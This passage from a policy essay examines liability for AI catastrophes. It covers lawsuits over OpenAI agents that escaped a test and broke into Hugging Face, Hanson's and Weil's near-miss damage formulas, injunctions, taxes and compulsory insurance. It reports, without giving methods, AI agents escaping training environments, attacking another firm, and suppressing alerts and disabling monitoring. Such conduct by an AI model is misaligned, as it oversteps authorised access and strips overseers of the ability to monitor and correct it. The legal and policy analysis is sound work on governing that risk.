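California's suit followed on 16 November. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, his demands include court-ordered changes, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

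If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could reach a much larger sum by counting violations differently, and the profits might be larger still. But $400,000 is tiny compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright class action. A federal judge approved that settlement in July, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). Copyright holders had a recognised loss and could sue together, whereas the people a worse escape might have harmed have lost nothing so far, so a court has nothing to compensate.

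None of the three suits, as described in these reports, would compensate Hugging Face. They mostly ask judges to change OpenAI's future conduct.

There is less to report about insurers. On 20 July, Claims Journal ran a story on growing interest in AI exclusions, which are clauses that remove AI losses from a policy. OpenAI didn't announce its part in the attack until the next day, so the announcement can't explain that interest.

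### What made the companies change

OpenAI described its main response on 26 August, a month before LASST sued. It promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The Hugging Face lawsuits therefore can't have prompted these measures, though the prospect of them might have, since OpenAI's lawyers must have considered the possibility of claims.

Still, there are simpler explanations. OpenAI had received a lot of bad publicity, its customers had reason to worry about its agents, and its own staff presumably didn't want another attack. After OpenAI's admission, the publicity around its accident led Anthropic to carry out the internal review that found Anthropic's own break-ins.

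The law against blaming the AI had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it didn't prevent the attack. One failure is weak evidence of how well a law deters, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented. But OpenAI could reasonably have expected a break-in of this kind to cost it very little in damages, especially if small victims can't afford to sue.

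During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, roughly three times as many as it had made public. Bonta complains that it still refused to give details and answered his subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, but so could security concerns. OpenAI denies being secretive. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and had published technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

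The new safeguards seem to have worked only partly. On 20 September, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, a clear improvement on July, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. The Associated Press also reports that the company said in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

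OpenAI also paused the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the last week of September because of security concerns. No court had ordered the pause, which probably cost far more than any penalty yet in prospect. Florida went to court that same week, so we can't tell how much of the decision came from the company's own caution and how much from pressure by the public and officials.

Liability may be having more effect on chatbots. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, according to the Associated Press, and the company has pointed to the protections for children it has built into ChatGPT. If the threat of such lawsuits encouraged those protections, liability is preventing some injuries. But a filter that protects children from a chatbot does little to keep an AI agent inside a test environment.

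## Charging a small accident for the catastrophe it might have been

Ordinary damages depend on the harm an accident caused. If an AI agent escapes from a test and does $1 million of damage, its developer owes $1 million, even if the agent could easily have done $1 trillion. Gabriel Weil and the economist Robin Hanson have each proposed making the developer pay for some of the difference. Their proposals challenge the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Nobody can collect damages after extinction, but a court could charge the developer for the risk of extinction after a smaller accident, while the court still exists and the developer still has money.

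### Making up for defendants who escape

Economists have long argued that courts should award damages greater than the harm when defendants often escape liability for it. Suppose each leak from a factory does $1 million of damage, but the victims can trace only one leak in four. If the factory's owner pays $1 million for each traced leak, the expected payment is $250,000 per leak, and the owner will take too little care. If the owner pays $4 million for each traced leak, the expected payment is $1 million per leak, which is the true cost. The rule is to divide the harm by the probability that the defendant will have to pay. Jeremy Bentham had an early version in 1802.

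Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that deterrence ordinarily justifies punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Whether he behaved wickedly doesn't matter on this view. Calandrillo (2012) agrees, and would have courts award punitive damages to offset the chance of escape even when the defendant's conduct was far from egregious.

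No multiplier can work for extinction itself, so Hanson and Weil attach the missing penalty to a near miss.

Criminal law does something similar when it punishes attempts. Weil told Filan that someone who tries to kill a person gets a longer sentence than someone who merely beats a person up, even if both victims survive. The parallel is loose, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill and AI developers don't intend to kill anyone. Drunk driving may be closer, since the law punishes drunk drivers for the danger they create even when they get home safely.

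Filan suggested a more vivid case, in which the US Air Force accidentally drops a nuclear bomb on a farmer's field. The bomb doesn't explode, but five of its six safeguards fail. The farmer sues for his lost crops and for the explosion that nearly happened. Weil doubted that the lawsuit would do much good, because the government has special protections against being sued and doesn't respond to costs as a profit-making company does. His proposal would let people injured by a private company's AI make the same argument as the farmer.

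### Hanson's checklist

Hanson set out the older and simpler proposal in a blog post, *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself extremely quickly, hides its changed goals or breaks free of its owners, and kills everyone. Hanson was less worried about this than many people, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger was great and do little harm if it wasn't.

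The scenario requires many specific things to go wrong, so Hanson thinks there would plausibly be many near misses for every full disaster. For instance, an AI system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape its owners but be unable to do much damage. A developer who had to pay heavily for these accidents, and more for those that came closer to disaster, would also work to avoid the worst case.

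He proposes strict liability, with damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where

- D is the total the developer owes;
- H is the harm the victims suffered;
- M is a fixed sum greater than zero, which legislators would choose;
- F is a multiplier greater than one, which they would also choose;
- N is the number of conditions, out of a list of eight, that contributed to the harm.

The eight conditions are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, was negligently monitored by its owners, greatly changed its values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

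Hanson doesn't set values for M and F. Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3. If a system met three of the eight conditions and did $10 million of harm, its developer would owe ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³, or $540 million. The developer would owe $1.62 billion if the system met four conditions and about $131 billion if it met all eight. Because M is added to the harm before multiplying, the developer of a system that met all eight conditions would owe almost $66 billion even if it did only $1,000 of harm.

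The scheme's main attraction is that a jury would never have to estimate the probability of extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that AI will kill everyone, said he could see it helping if governments enforced it worldwide. But whoever chooses F still has to decide how much the danger matters. Raising F from 3 to 5 would increase the largest of those awards from $131 billion to $7.8 trillion.

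Weil told Filan that the formula struck him as fairly arbitrary. It gives each condition the same weight, although a system that fights its owners for control is surely more alarming than one that can do many kinds of task. Many of the conditions are also matters of degree. A jury would have to decide whether a system that helped write some of its own training code was "self-improving", and with F at 3, a yes would triple the damages. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects they would still have a lot.

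### Weil's formula and the drug trial

Weil wants the damages to follow the risk itself. The developer should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm it expects to cause, including the harm nobody could ever sue over. Each successful plaintiff would receive compensation plus a share of punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

where

- S is the plaintiff's punitive damages;
- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to collect (a sum of money, unlike Hanson's N);
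- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages;
- CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct;
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's kind of injury;
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

To find N, a jury would multiply the harm from each uninsurable catastrophe by its probability when the developer trained or released the system, then add the results. In an example Weil gave Filan, a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the first risk adds $1 billion to N and the second adds $80 billion.

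The line between insurable and uninsurable harm would depend on the company. Weil would begin by assuming a low limit, such as $10 billion, which tends to be the most that current policies cover. If a company showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harms up to that amount and N would include only the larger ones.

Weil's main illustration is the drug trial in which an AI system's deception did $10 million of harm, or $100,000 to each of 100 participants. He supposes that the jury also finds that releasing the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. N is therefore $2 billion. Each participant suffered 1 per cent of the actual harm and so receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

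The elasticities cancel out here because everyone suffered the same kind of injury. Suppose instead that half of the $10 million came from the deception and the other half came from the system charging patients' cards twice. If precautions against deception reduce the risk of catastrophe in proportion and precautions against billing errors don't reduce it at all, the elasticities are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5. Each deceived participant would then receive $40 million, and the overcharged patients would receive no punitive damages. The company would still pay $2 billion in total, but all of it would be for the deception, because that is the kind of accident that resembles a catastrophe.

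This is Weil's main protection against companies that remove the warning shots without removing the danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says it is really important that the formula weight elasticity heavily. But the evidence from railways, refineries and language models suggests that juries would have very little to base the number on.

### Why $2 billion is too little

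The drug-trial award is correct only if the accident was certain to happen. Suppose that, when the company released the system, there was a 10 per cent chance of an accident like this one. The company would then expect to pay 10 per cent of $2 billion, or $200 million, for a risk that costs society $2 billion. In the other 90 per cent of cases it would pay nothing, although it took the same risk.

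The problem is the value used for CT. Weil defines CT as the expected compensable harm, but he also describes estimating it by working out how much harm the system has actually done, and in the drug trial he uses the actual harm of $10 million. The accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected harm was only $1 million. Each participant's share of the expected harm is therefore ten times as large as their share of the actual harm, and each should receive $200 million, for a total of $20 billion.

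In general, if a near miss has probability q, the punitive award has to be N / q for the company to expect to pay N:

q × (N / q) = N

This is the same rule as for factory leaks. The company pays for the risk only if a near miss happens, so the court has to divide the charge for that risk by the probability of a near miss.

Basing punitive damages on expected harm also makes it harder for a company to profit by preventing near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If a cheap filter halves the chance of a near miss but doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, each award doubles, and the company still expects to pay N. If awards were based on actual harm, the filter would halve the company's expected punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that even with expected harm, a company that eliminated near misses completely would owe nothing.

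Juries may find the correct rule strange. If two companies took the same risk of catastrophe and had the same accident, the company whose accident was less likely would have to pay more.

### When the company can't pay for the near miss

The bill for a near miss can itself bankrupt the company. In the running example, a company with $100 billion has a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion. Suppose the smaller accident is a near miss. The risk of extinction costs society $80 billion in expectation, so the punitive award should be

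$80 billion ÷ 1% = $8 trillion

This is 80 times everything the company owns. The court and the company both still exist, but the company can't pay this amount for the near miss any more than it could have paid for a trillion-dollar disaster.

Write p for the probability of extinction, V for the loss, q for the probability of a near miss and A for the company's assets and insurance. The award is pV / q, and the company can pay it only if

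p ≤ qA / V

In the example, the largest extinction risk that the scheme can fully price is about 1 in 80 million, or about 1 in 89 million if the victims' $10 billion in compensation comes out of the same assets. The table shows how the limit changes.

| Chance of a near miss | $10 billion to pay with | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 80 million |
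| 1 in 100 | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 80 million | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

The figure based on Jones's estimate, a 1 per cent risk of extinction spread over a thousand releases, is 1 in 100,000 for each release. The table covers that risk only in its bottom right-hand corner, where the company has a trillion dollars and the near miss is certain to happen.

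Weil recognises the limit but expresses it as a ratio. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every uninsurable catastrophe, he writes, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount anyone can insure, but with only ten warning shots they probably won't make developers address the most extreme risks. The running example has 10,000 near misses for every extinction, but it would need 800,000 for punitive damages to deal with a harm that large.

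The scheme works very well below the limit. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 100 million, the award would be $80 billion, which the company could pay. A precaution that halved only the risk of extinction would halve the award and save the company $400 million in expectation, which is exactly what the precaution is worth to society.

Any award above the limit for a near miss takes everything the company has. In the running example, the company's expected liability rises from $110 million to $1.01 billion, which is still only about $1.26 for every $100 of expected harm. The next table shows how much the company would now pay for each precaution.

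| What the precaution halves | Under ordinary damages | With near-miss damages | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three risks | $55 million | $505 million | $40.1 billion |
| Only the compensable accident | $50 million | $500 million | $50 million |
| Only the bankrupting accident | $5 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| Only extinction | Nothing | Nothing | $40 billion |

The top row supports Weil. Waiting six months for better safety tools, at a cost of about $500 million, was far too expensive for the company under ordinary damages. With near-miss damages, the company would just about choose to wait if waiting halved all three risks.

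The other rows are worrying. The company still gains nothing from a precaution that reduces only the risk of extinction, because halving an $8 trillion award leaves $4 trillion, which it can't pay either. But it would spend up to $500 million on a filter worth only $50 million to society. The prospect of a larger award no longer deters it from using filters, since the award can double without costing the company any more.

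The scheme also makes the worst trades more tempting. The training method that halves the chance of the smaller accident but doubles the chance of extinction was worth about $50 million to the company under ordinary damages, and would be worth about $500 million under near-miss damages. Near-miss damages multiply the incentive to prevent near misses by ten. This helps if the precautions against near misses also prevent catastrophes, but could do harm if they don't.

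An insurance requirement would raise A, but the limit would rise only in proportion. The company in the running example would therefore need $8 trillion of cover for the award to work as intended.

### Estimating a catastrophe that didn't happen

A jury can use medical bills to work out what a victim lost, but to work out N, it would have to decide how likely it was that a system would kill everyone, an event that didn't happen.

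Weil suggests building the estimate from individual routes to disaster. For each route, such as designing a pathogen, experts would estimate the chance that the system was capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If these were 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, that route would contribute a risk of one in a million. Adding up the risks from these routes would give a minimum, since the experts are bound to miss some routes. Weil has encouraged technical researchers to develop such methods, and mentions organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, as able to apply them.

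The jury should estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have when the company made its decision. Weil also thinks liability has the advantage that the jury will know how the system failed. These views are compatible if jurors treat the failure only as evidence of what the company knew or should have known. That would be hard for jurors who have just spent weeks hearing about the victims. But the company's lawyers could truthfully say that the catastrophe never happened and that the system is no longer in use.

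He also replies that anyone who wants to reduce AI risk has to estimate it, and that a regulator must do so earlier and with less information than a jury. He adds that juries needn't be accurate in each case, as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to what they expect to pay on average.

The first reply is only partly convincing. A regulator deciding whether to require a $50 million precaution that halves the risk of extinction doesn't need to know whether that risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, because the precaution is worth far more than $50 million in either case. But a jury has to set a specific award. In the running example, a risk of 1 in 100 million would mean an award of $80 billion, and a risk of 1 in a billion would mean $8 billion. The company could pay either, so the difference matters, but no test of an AI system can distinguish between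 such tiny probabilities. When the risk is large enough for experts to debate sensibly, the award is usually more than the company owns.

The limit on what a company can pay also undermines the second reply. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion, so they are right on average. After paying $10 billion in compensation, the company has only $90 billion left, so it would pay either $20 billion or $90 billion, an average of $55 billion. Random errors in both directions therefore reduce deterrence, because the company cannot pay the largest awards in full.

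A simpler rule might make awards more predictable. Filan asked Weil about spending a year designing a checklist that approximates Weil's formula but leaves juries little discretion. Weil said this would be very valuable, though he didn't think the technical knowledge existed yet. Judges would be unlikely to impose such a checklist on their own, but an expert could present it to a jury, and a legislature could write it into a statute.

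The jury would also have to put a value on the deaths, which existing American law would value at zero after a quick extinction. Weil admits that if punitive damages only bring forward the compensation a court would have awarded after the catastrophe, they should logically be zero too. He thinks courts would be very foolish to accept that conclusion. They could instead base the award on the value of the lives at risk, or legislatures could change the law on damages for death.

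### Malice, ratios and the Constitution

Weil's scheme would also require large changes to American law. Judges decide whether punitive damages are available, and current doctrine allows them only for malice or recklessness. Weil describes recklessness as conduct so bad that even a normal unreasonable person would have avoided it. A developer that tested its system as thoroughly as its competitors did would almost certainly not count as reckless, however large the risk it took.

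This requirement makes little sense if the purpose is deterrence, since a careful company can escape paying for a catastrophe just as easily as a careless one. Polinsky and Shavell made this argument more than twenty-five years ago, but courts didn't follow it. Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect courts to follow him either, since Polinsky and Shavell are much more prestigious than he is. Weil suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval and dislike punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

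Some developers might owe punitive damages under existing law. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that a court might well award them if a plaintiff can show that a developer released a model despite knowing of a highly significant risk that it would behave in a clearly harmful way. A developer that had recorded dozens of escapes could find it hard to deny that it knew. But such awards depend on how badly the developer seems to have behaved, and the amount could have little to do with the risk of extinction.

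Punishing developers for what they know also gives them a reason not to learn about the risks of their systems. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage them from investigating and disclosing those risks, which he considers especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover them. Weil's standard would help a little, because it also covers what a developer should have known. But an outside expert would struggle to show what a test would have found if nobody ran it.

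Constitutional limits are another barrier, because the Supreme Court has held that the Due Process Clause restricts how large punitive damages can be relative to compensation. Law Journal Newsletters' *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (2008) mentions two of the leading cases, *BMW v. Gore* (1996) and *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). Calandrillo describes the resulting ceiling as ten times the compensatory damages and says it makes "zero sense" economically. Weil describes a less strict limit, saying that courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples but that some precedents support them.

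In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Limiting them to ten times the compensation would reduce them from $2 billion to $100 million, or 5 per cent of the amount implied by Weil's figures. The limit would make no difference in the running example, because ten times $10 billion is more than the company could pay after compensating the victims. The limit therefore matters most after small accidents, which a company could afford to pay for in full and which society would prefer to learn from.

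Weil replies that the Court's concern is partly about fair warning. A company that had no reason to expect a $2 billion penalty for a $10 million injury can reasonably complain, but its complaint would be weaker if a legislature had announced the formula years earlier. He doesn't claim this settles the matter, and the Court would still have to accept the argument.

Another reason Weil thinks legislation is more likely than a change by the courts is that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on harm that didn't happen, and judges have no obvious way to make an exception for AI alone. But he says legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and some state legislators told him they were afraid of the technology lobby. He hopes that after some future scare, when people are seriously discussing a ban on training larger models, a law that makes companies pay for their risks will look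 moderate.

A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable, allow class actions, and give people six years after discovering an injury to sue. Strict liability would make it easier for the victims of a near miss to win compensation. A legislature would also have to change the rules on punitive damages to make the developer pay for the catastrophe that might have happened.

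### Benefits that the developer doesn't receive

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability because a developer that paid for every risk might hold back systems that would do more good than harm. He gives the example of a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. Criminals could use it to break into computers, but its release might help defenders more. Its developer would pay for the break-ins and receive only part of the benefit from better defences.

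Near-miss damages would worsen this problem. Suppose a release would bring society $100 billion in benefits and $80 billion in expected harm, and the developer would earn $20 billion from it. The release is worthwhile, but a developer that expected to pay the full $80 billion would cancel it.

Weil would deal with this by subsidising the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. He regards excusing companies from liability for their risks as a badly targeted subsidy, because it rewards dangerous projects as much as safe ones. This seems right in principle, though the government would have to estimate the benefits about as well as a jury estimates the risks. For the largest risks, the objection is mostly theoretical, because the developer couldn't pay damages large enough to deter it too much.

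### Trout's critique

In 2024, Cristian Trout objected that Weil's proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages that might be unconstitutional and would require a major shift across all of tort law. He also thought that harms correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find, that courts' estimates would be ad hoc and highly variable, and that the signal to companies would be too indirect and noisy to make them more careful. Trout would prefer that the government charge developers a fee before any harm occurs.

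Weil accepts that changing the law of punitive damages for AI alone would be strange, but he expects a general change to have little effect on other industries. Regulations already displace much of tort law in other industries that could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear power. Where they don't, as perhaps in some private laboratories that make viruses more dangerous for research, he would welcome higher damages, because work that a laboratory can't afford to insure may not be worth the risk.

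The events of 2026 support Trout's worry about finding the right accidents. To award damages under Weil's formula for the attack on Hugging Face, a jury would first have had to decide whether the attack was a near miss. Two reasonable juries could have made awards that differed by billions of dollars.

His complaint about the signal is less persuasive. A company ordered to pay $2 billion learns that a jury thought its system dangerous, without learning how to make it safer. But nobody else knows how to make such systems reliably safe either, and Weil prefers liability because it leaves the search for a solution to the people with the most expertise. A company could also do some of that work before the trial, by running the tests that a jury would later rely on and fixing the problems they revealed.

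The danger that companies would spend the money on lawyers looks more serious with near-miss damages. In the running example, lawyers who won half of the company's cases would save it an expected $505 million, compared with $55 million under ordinary damages. They would have to persuade the jury that the accident wasn't a near miss at all, not just that the risk was smaller, because an award a tenth as large would still bankrupt the company. A company could easily spend hundreds of millions of dollars on that argument.

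Larger awards would also attract lawyers for the victims. Hugging Face decided against suing partly because it couldn't afford a long lawsuit against a much larger company, but many law firms would take a claim worth $2 billion in return for a share of the award. Hanson and Weil have both suggested sending some of the extra money to someone other than the victims. This would avoid paying a person $20 million for a $100,000 injury, and the developer's incentives would be the same as long as the victims still sued. If their share were too small, they might not, and the developer would then pay nothing, even for the harm it had caused.

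## Court orders, charges and rules that act before the harm

Damages can be collected only if the courts survive the harm. A judge who forbids an experiment, or an official who collects a charge, needs a working legal system only when the order is made or the charge is paid. People who doubt that liability can deter extinction therefore tend to favour measures that act before the harm.

The economics behind this preference goes back to *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, in which Shavell (1983) named four things that should decide between liability and regulation: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for all the harm they do, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run.

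For advanced AI, developers understand their systems far better than officials do, which favours liability over regulation. Liability is probably also cheaper to run, since courts spend nothing on companies that never hurt anyone, while a regulator has to check them all. Regulation has the advantage when companies couldn't pay for the harm they cause or could escape being sued. Extinction is the extreme case of both, because no company could pay for it and no one would be left to sue.

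Shavell thought societies had been broadly sensible to leave typical accidents to liability and directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, he found that it is generally best to use both methods, because neither produces the right amount of care alone. The regulator doesn't know enough, and the prospect of damages is too weak.

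### Why some lawyers put regulation first

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would probably choose administrative regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because there is a limit to what a company can pay. They also note that judges sometimes reduce liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" liability unfair. A claim can take years or decades to reach judgment, and most claims settle before a court says anything new about the law. Some victims, such as someone whose bank password a thief stole with a model's help, will never learn that AI was involved.

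They still want to keep tort law once regulation is in place. Courts can judge each case on its facts when technology changes faster than the rules, and dozens of courts are harder for a company to lobby than one agency.

Ramakrishnan has since become more pessimistic about liability. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the common law of torts was a better foundation than detailed regulation, which might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. In his 2026 article for the Yale Journal on Regulation, he says such capabilities are now emerging and calls ex post liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

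One perverse effect of liability is that it gives developers a reason not to look for dangers. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason, but safety agencies can order them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks nothing comparable offsets this incentive for AI developers.

Liability can favour the riskier way of releasing a model. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, it can log how people use it, and a victim of a cyberattack may be able to use the logs to prove which model the attacker used. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it has no such logs, so the victim may never be able to prove which model was used.

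Ramakrishnan also worries that a company that has caused a disaster may take new risks before it loses the lawsuit, which economists call gambling for resurrection. Suppose a company with $100 billion expects to owe $95 billion for an accident and is considering a rushed release with an even chance of earning $60 billion or causing another $60 billion of harm. Before the accident, this gamble was worth nothing on average. Now it would leave the company's owners with either $65 billion or nothing, an average of $32.5 billion, compared with $5 billion if they stay cautious.

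Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could repair the incentives by adding extra damages when a developer failed to disclose an incident, didn't employ independent evaluators, or skipped a precaution that a comparable competitor had taken. They could also make directors personally liable after some catastrophes. These measures all require a successful lawsuit, so none would apply after extinction. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough even for lesser harms. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent people the power to check that they do.

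### Asking a judge to stop the experiment

An injunction is a court order to do or not do something. Anyone who disobeys it can be fined or jailed for contempt, even if the disobedience hurts nobody, so the threat doesn't depend on a lawsuit after the harm.

Courts routinely issue some preventive orders. Massachusetts courts issued 46,265 restraining orders in a single year in the mid-1990s, mostly in domestic violence cases, and applicants didn't need to have been injured already. But American courts rarely order someone to stop being careless. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson explains that injury is part of the definition of negligence, and nobody knows in advance whether carelessness will injure anyone. People who fear a careless driver also don't know which driver to sue. When they do know who is dangerous, they can usually call the police or a regulator.

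The Large Hadron Collider was an exception, because the critics knew exactly which machine they feared and no regulator was responsible for it. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii in March 2008. Treaties make it hard to sue CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, in Switzerland or France, so they mainly targeted American agencies that had helped pay for it. According to Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009), the United States had contributed about $531 million, less than a tenth of the cost, and the plaintiffs argued that it should have prepared an environmental impact statement first. Even if they had won, the National Environmental Policy Act would only have required a pause while officials wrote the statement.

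Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), on 26 September because the American contribution to the collider was too small to give her court power over the project. She wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that the plaintiffs take it to politicians. By then CERN had already run the collider for nine days before it broke down. If the critics had been right about the danger, her ruling might have come too late.

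Wagner lost his appeal in 2010, when the collider was running at half its full energy. The judges found no "credible threat of harm", according to the news report *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reprints their short opinion, which adds that the destruction of the Earth would in no way be attributable to the US government's failure to write an environmental statement.

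In Germany, a woman who lived in Zurich asked the Federal Constitutional Court to make the government act against CERN's experiments. CERN had 20 member states at the time, each with one vote on its council, so even a victory might have changed only one vote. The court rejected her complaint in February 2010. It held that the size of the feared harm didn't excuse her from showing at least a conceivable link between the experiments and the end of the world. Otherwise, anyone could block any research project by predicting a large enough disaster.

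This reasoning is hard to fault, but an American court had been much more willing to act on a small chance of death. In the 1940s, a coal company in eastern Kentucky planned to remove the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway sued because the mountainside might slide onto its track. The trial judge refused to stop the mining because he thought that some slipping was probable but that a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed him in 1946. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely, but said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

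Taken literally, that sentence would forbid driving. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if the size of a probability matters less than whether the claimant can explain how the harm would happen. Everyone in the Kentucky case understood how a landslide could kill passengers, but the German court thought the woman in Zurich had offered little more than a general distrust of physics.

AI critics are somewhere in between. They can point to the developers who signed a statement about extinction, and to agents that have escaped from tests and attacked other companies. But people still dispute the steps that would lead from such an escape to everyone's death.

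Multiplying the probability by the harm doesn't help a judge much here. In 1986 Posner, by then on the bench, proposed that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the probability that the plaintiff is in the right, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff from wrongly refusing the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant from wrongly granting it. CERN had an annual budget of a little over $900 million in 2008. If a year's delay wasted all of that, and extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the judge should stop the collider if there is more than about a 1 in 90 million chance that it would otherwise destroy the world. No witness can say whether the real figure is above or below that. In the words of one of Johnson's headings, the cost-benefit formula "blows up".

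Johnson proposes that judges examine the people behind a safety assessment instead. They could ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether anyone had been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence had affected the result. Courts already make similar judgments when they decide which witness to believe.

It would suit AI cases well. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch a model a day before a rival product from Google. OpenAI says its testing was thorough. A judge can find out who is right without estimating the probability of extinction. She could also ask who paid the experts. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the organisations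 that test AI models, and thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these experts still own shares in the companies.

An AI developer based in California isn't protected by a treaty as CERN was, so critics have a better chance of finding a court with power over it. Standing to sue will remain a problem for private groups such as LASST, though much less for a state attorney general who sues on behalf of the public. Secrecy is a harder problem, because people outside the company can't ask a judge to stop a training run they haven't heard of. CERN announced its plans years in advance, but outsiders knew nothing about OpenAI's July test until its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

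Johnson remarks that if a world accelerator safety agency had existed, an injunction against a collider that broke the agency's standards would have been "a slam dunk". Injunctions are easiest to get when a legislature has already written rules for the judge to enforce.

### Charging for the risk in advance

A charge lets the developer proceed if it pays for the danger. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, compares such a tax with damages. With damages, the state needn't estimate the expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs, but a tax works even when injurers would escape a lawsuit. He concludes that the law should make full use of liability and add a tax only for the part of the harm that would otherwise go unpaid.

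The company in the running example expects to cause $80.2 billion of harm and to pay $110 million in damages, so the tax on its release should be the difference, about $80.09 billion. The company has $100 billion and could pay the tax, but it would do so only if it expected to earn more than the tax from the release.

Charging in advance has a large advantage over waiting for a near miss, because the charge can be much smaller. A court that adds the risk of extinction to the damages for an accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening has to charge $8 trillion, because 99 times in 100 the accident doesn't happen and the court collects nothing. A tax official collects every time, so he needs to charge only $80 billion.

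A tax charged before release has an even greater advantage over damages when the company can't pay. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 100,000, the tax would be $800 billion. A bill that large after an accident would bankrupt the company and deter it no more than a bill for $100 billion. Charged before the release, it would work as a ban, because the company couldn't afford to pay it.

Even if the company can pay the $80 billion tax, it then has only $20 billion left to lose, so it has less reason to prevent ordinary accidents that would cost more than that. A government that collects the tax would probably have to make the company insure against those accidents too.

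#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance also replaces an uncertain future bill with a known premium due now. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on the one for American nuclear power. A developer would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Nobody else would be liable, and the law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance. Trout doubts that raising the cap much above, say, $200 billion would make anyone more careful.

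In the nuclear industry, insurers help oversee safety as well as pay claims. The main liability insurer sends specialised engineers to inspect plants. The companies' own mutual insurer requires its members to join an institute that also inspects them. When one utility didn't heed the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the board, which led to the dismissal of the utility's top executives. In his later work on regulation by insurance, Trout argues for a narrow insurance requirement for frontier AI. It would cover catastrophes instead of routine losses, encourage developers to form a specialised mutual, and prevent a developer from meeting the requirement solely through an insurer it owns itself.

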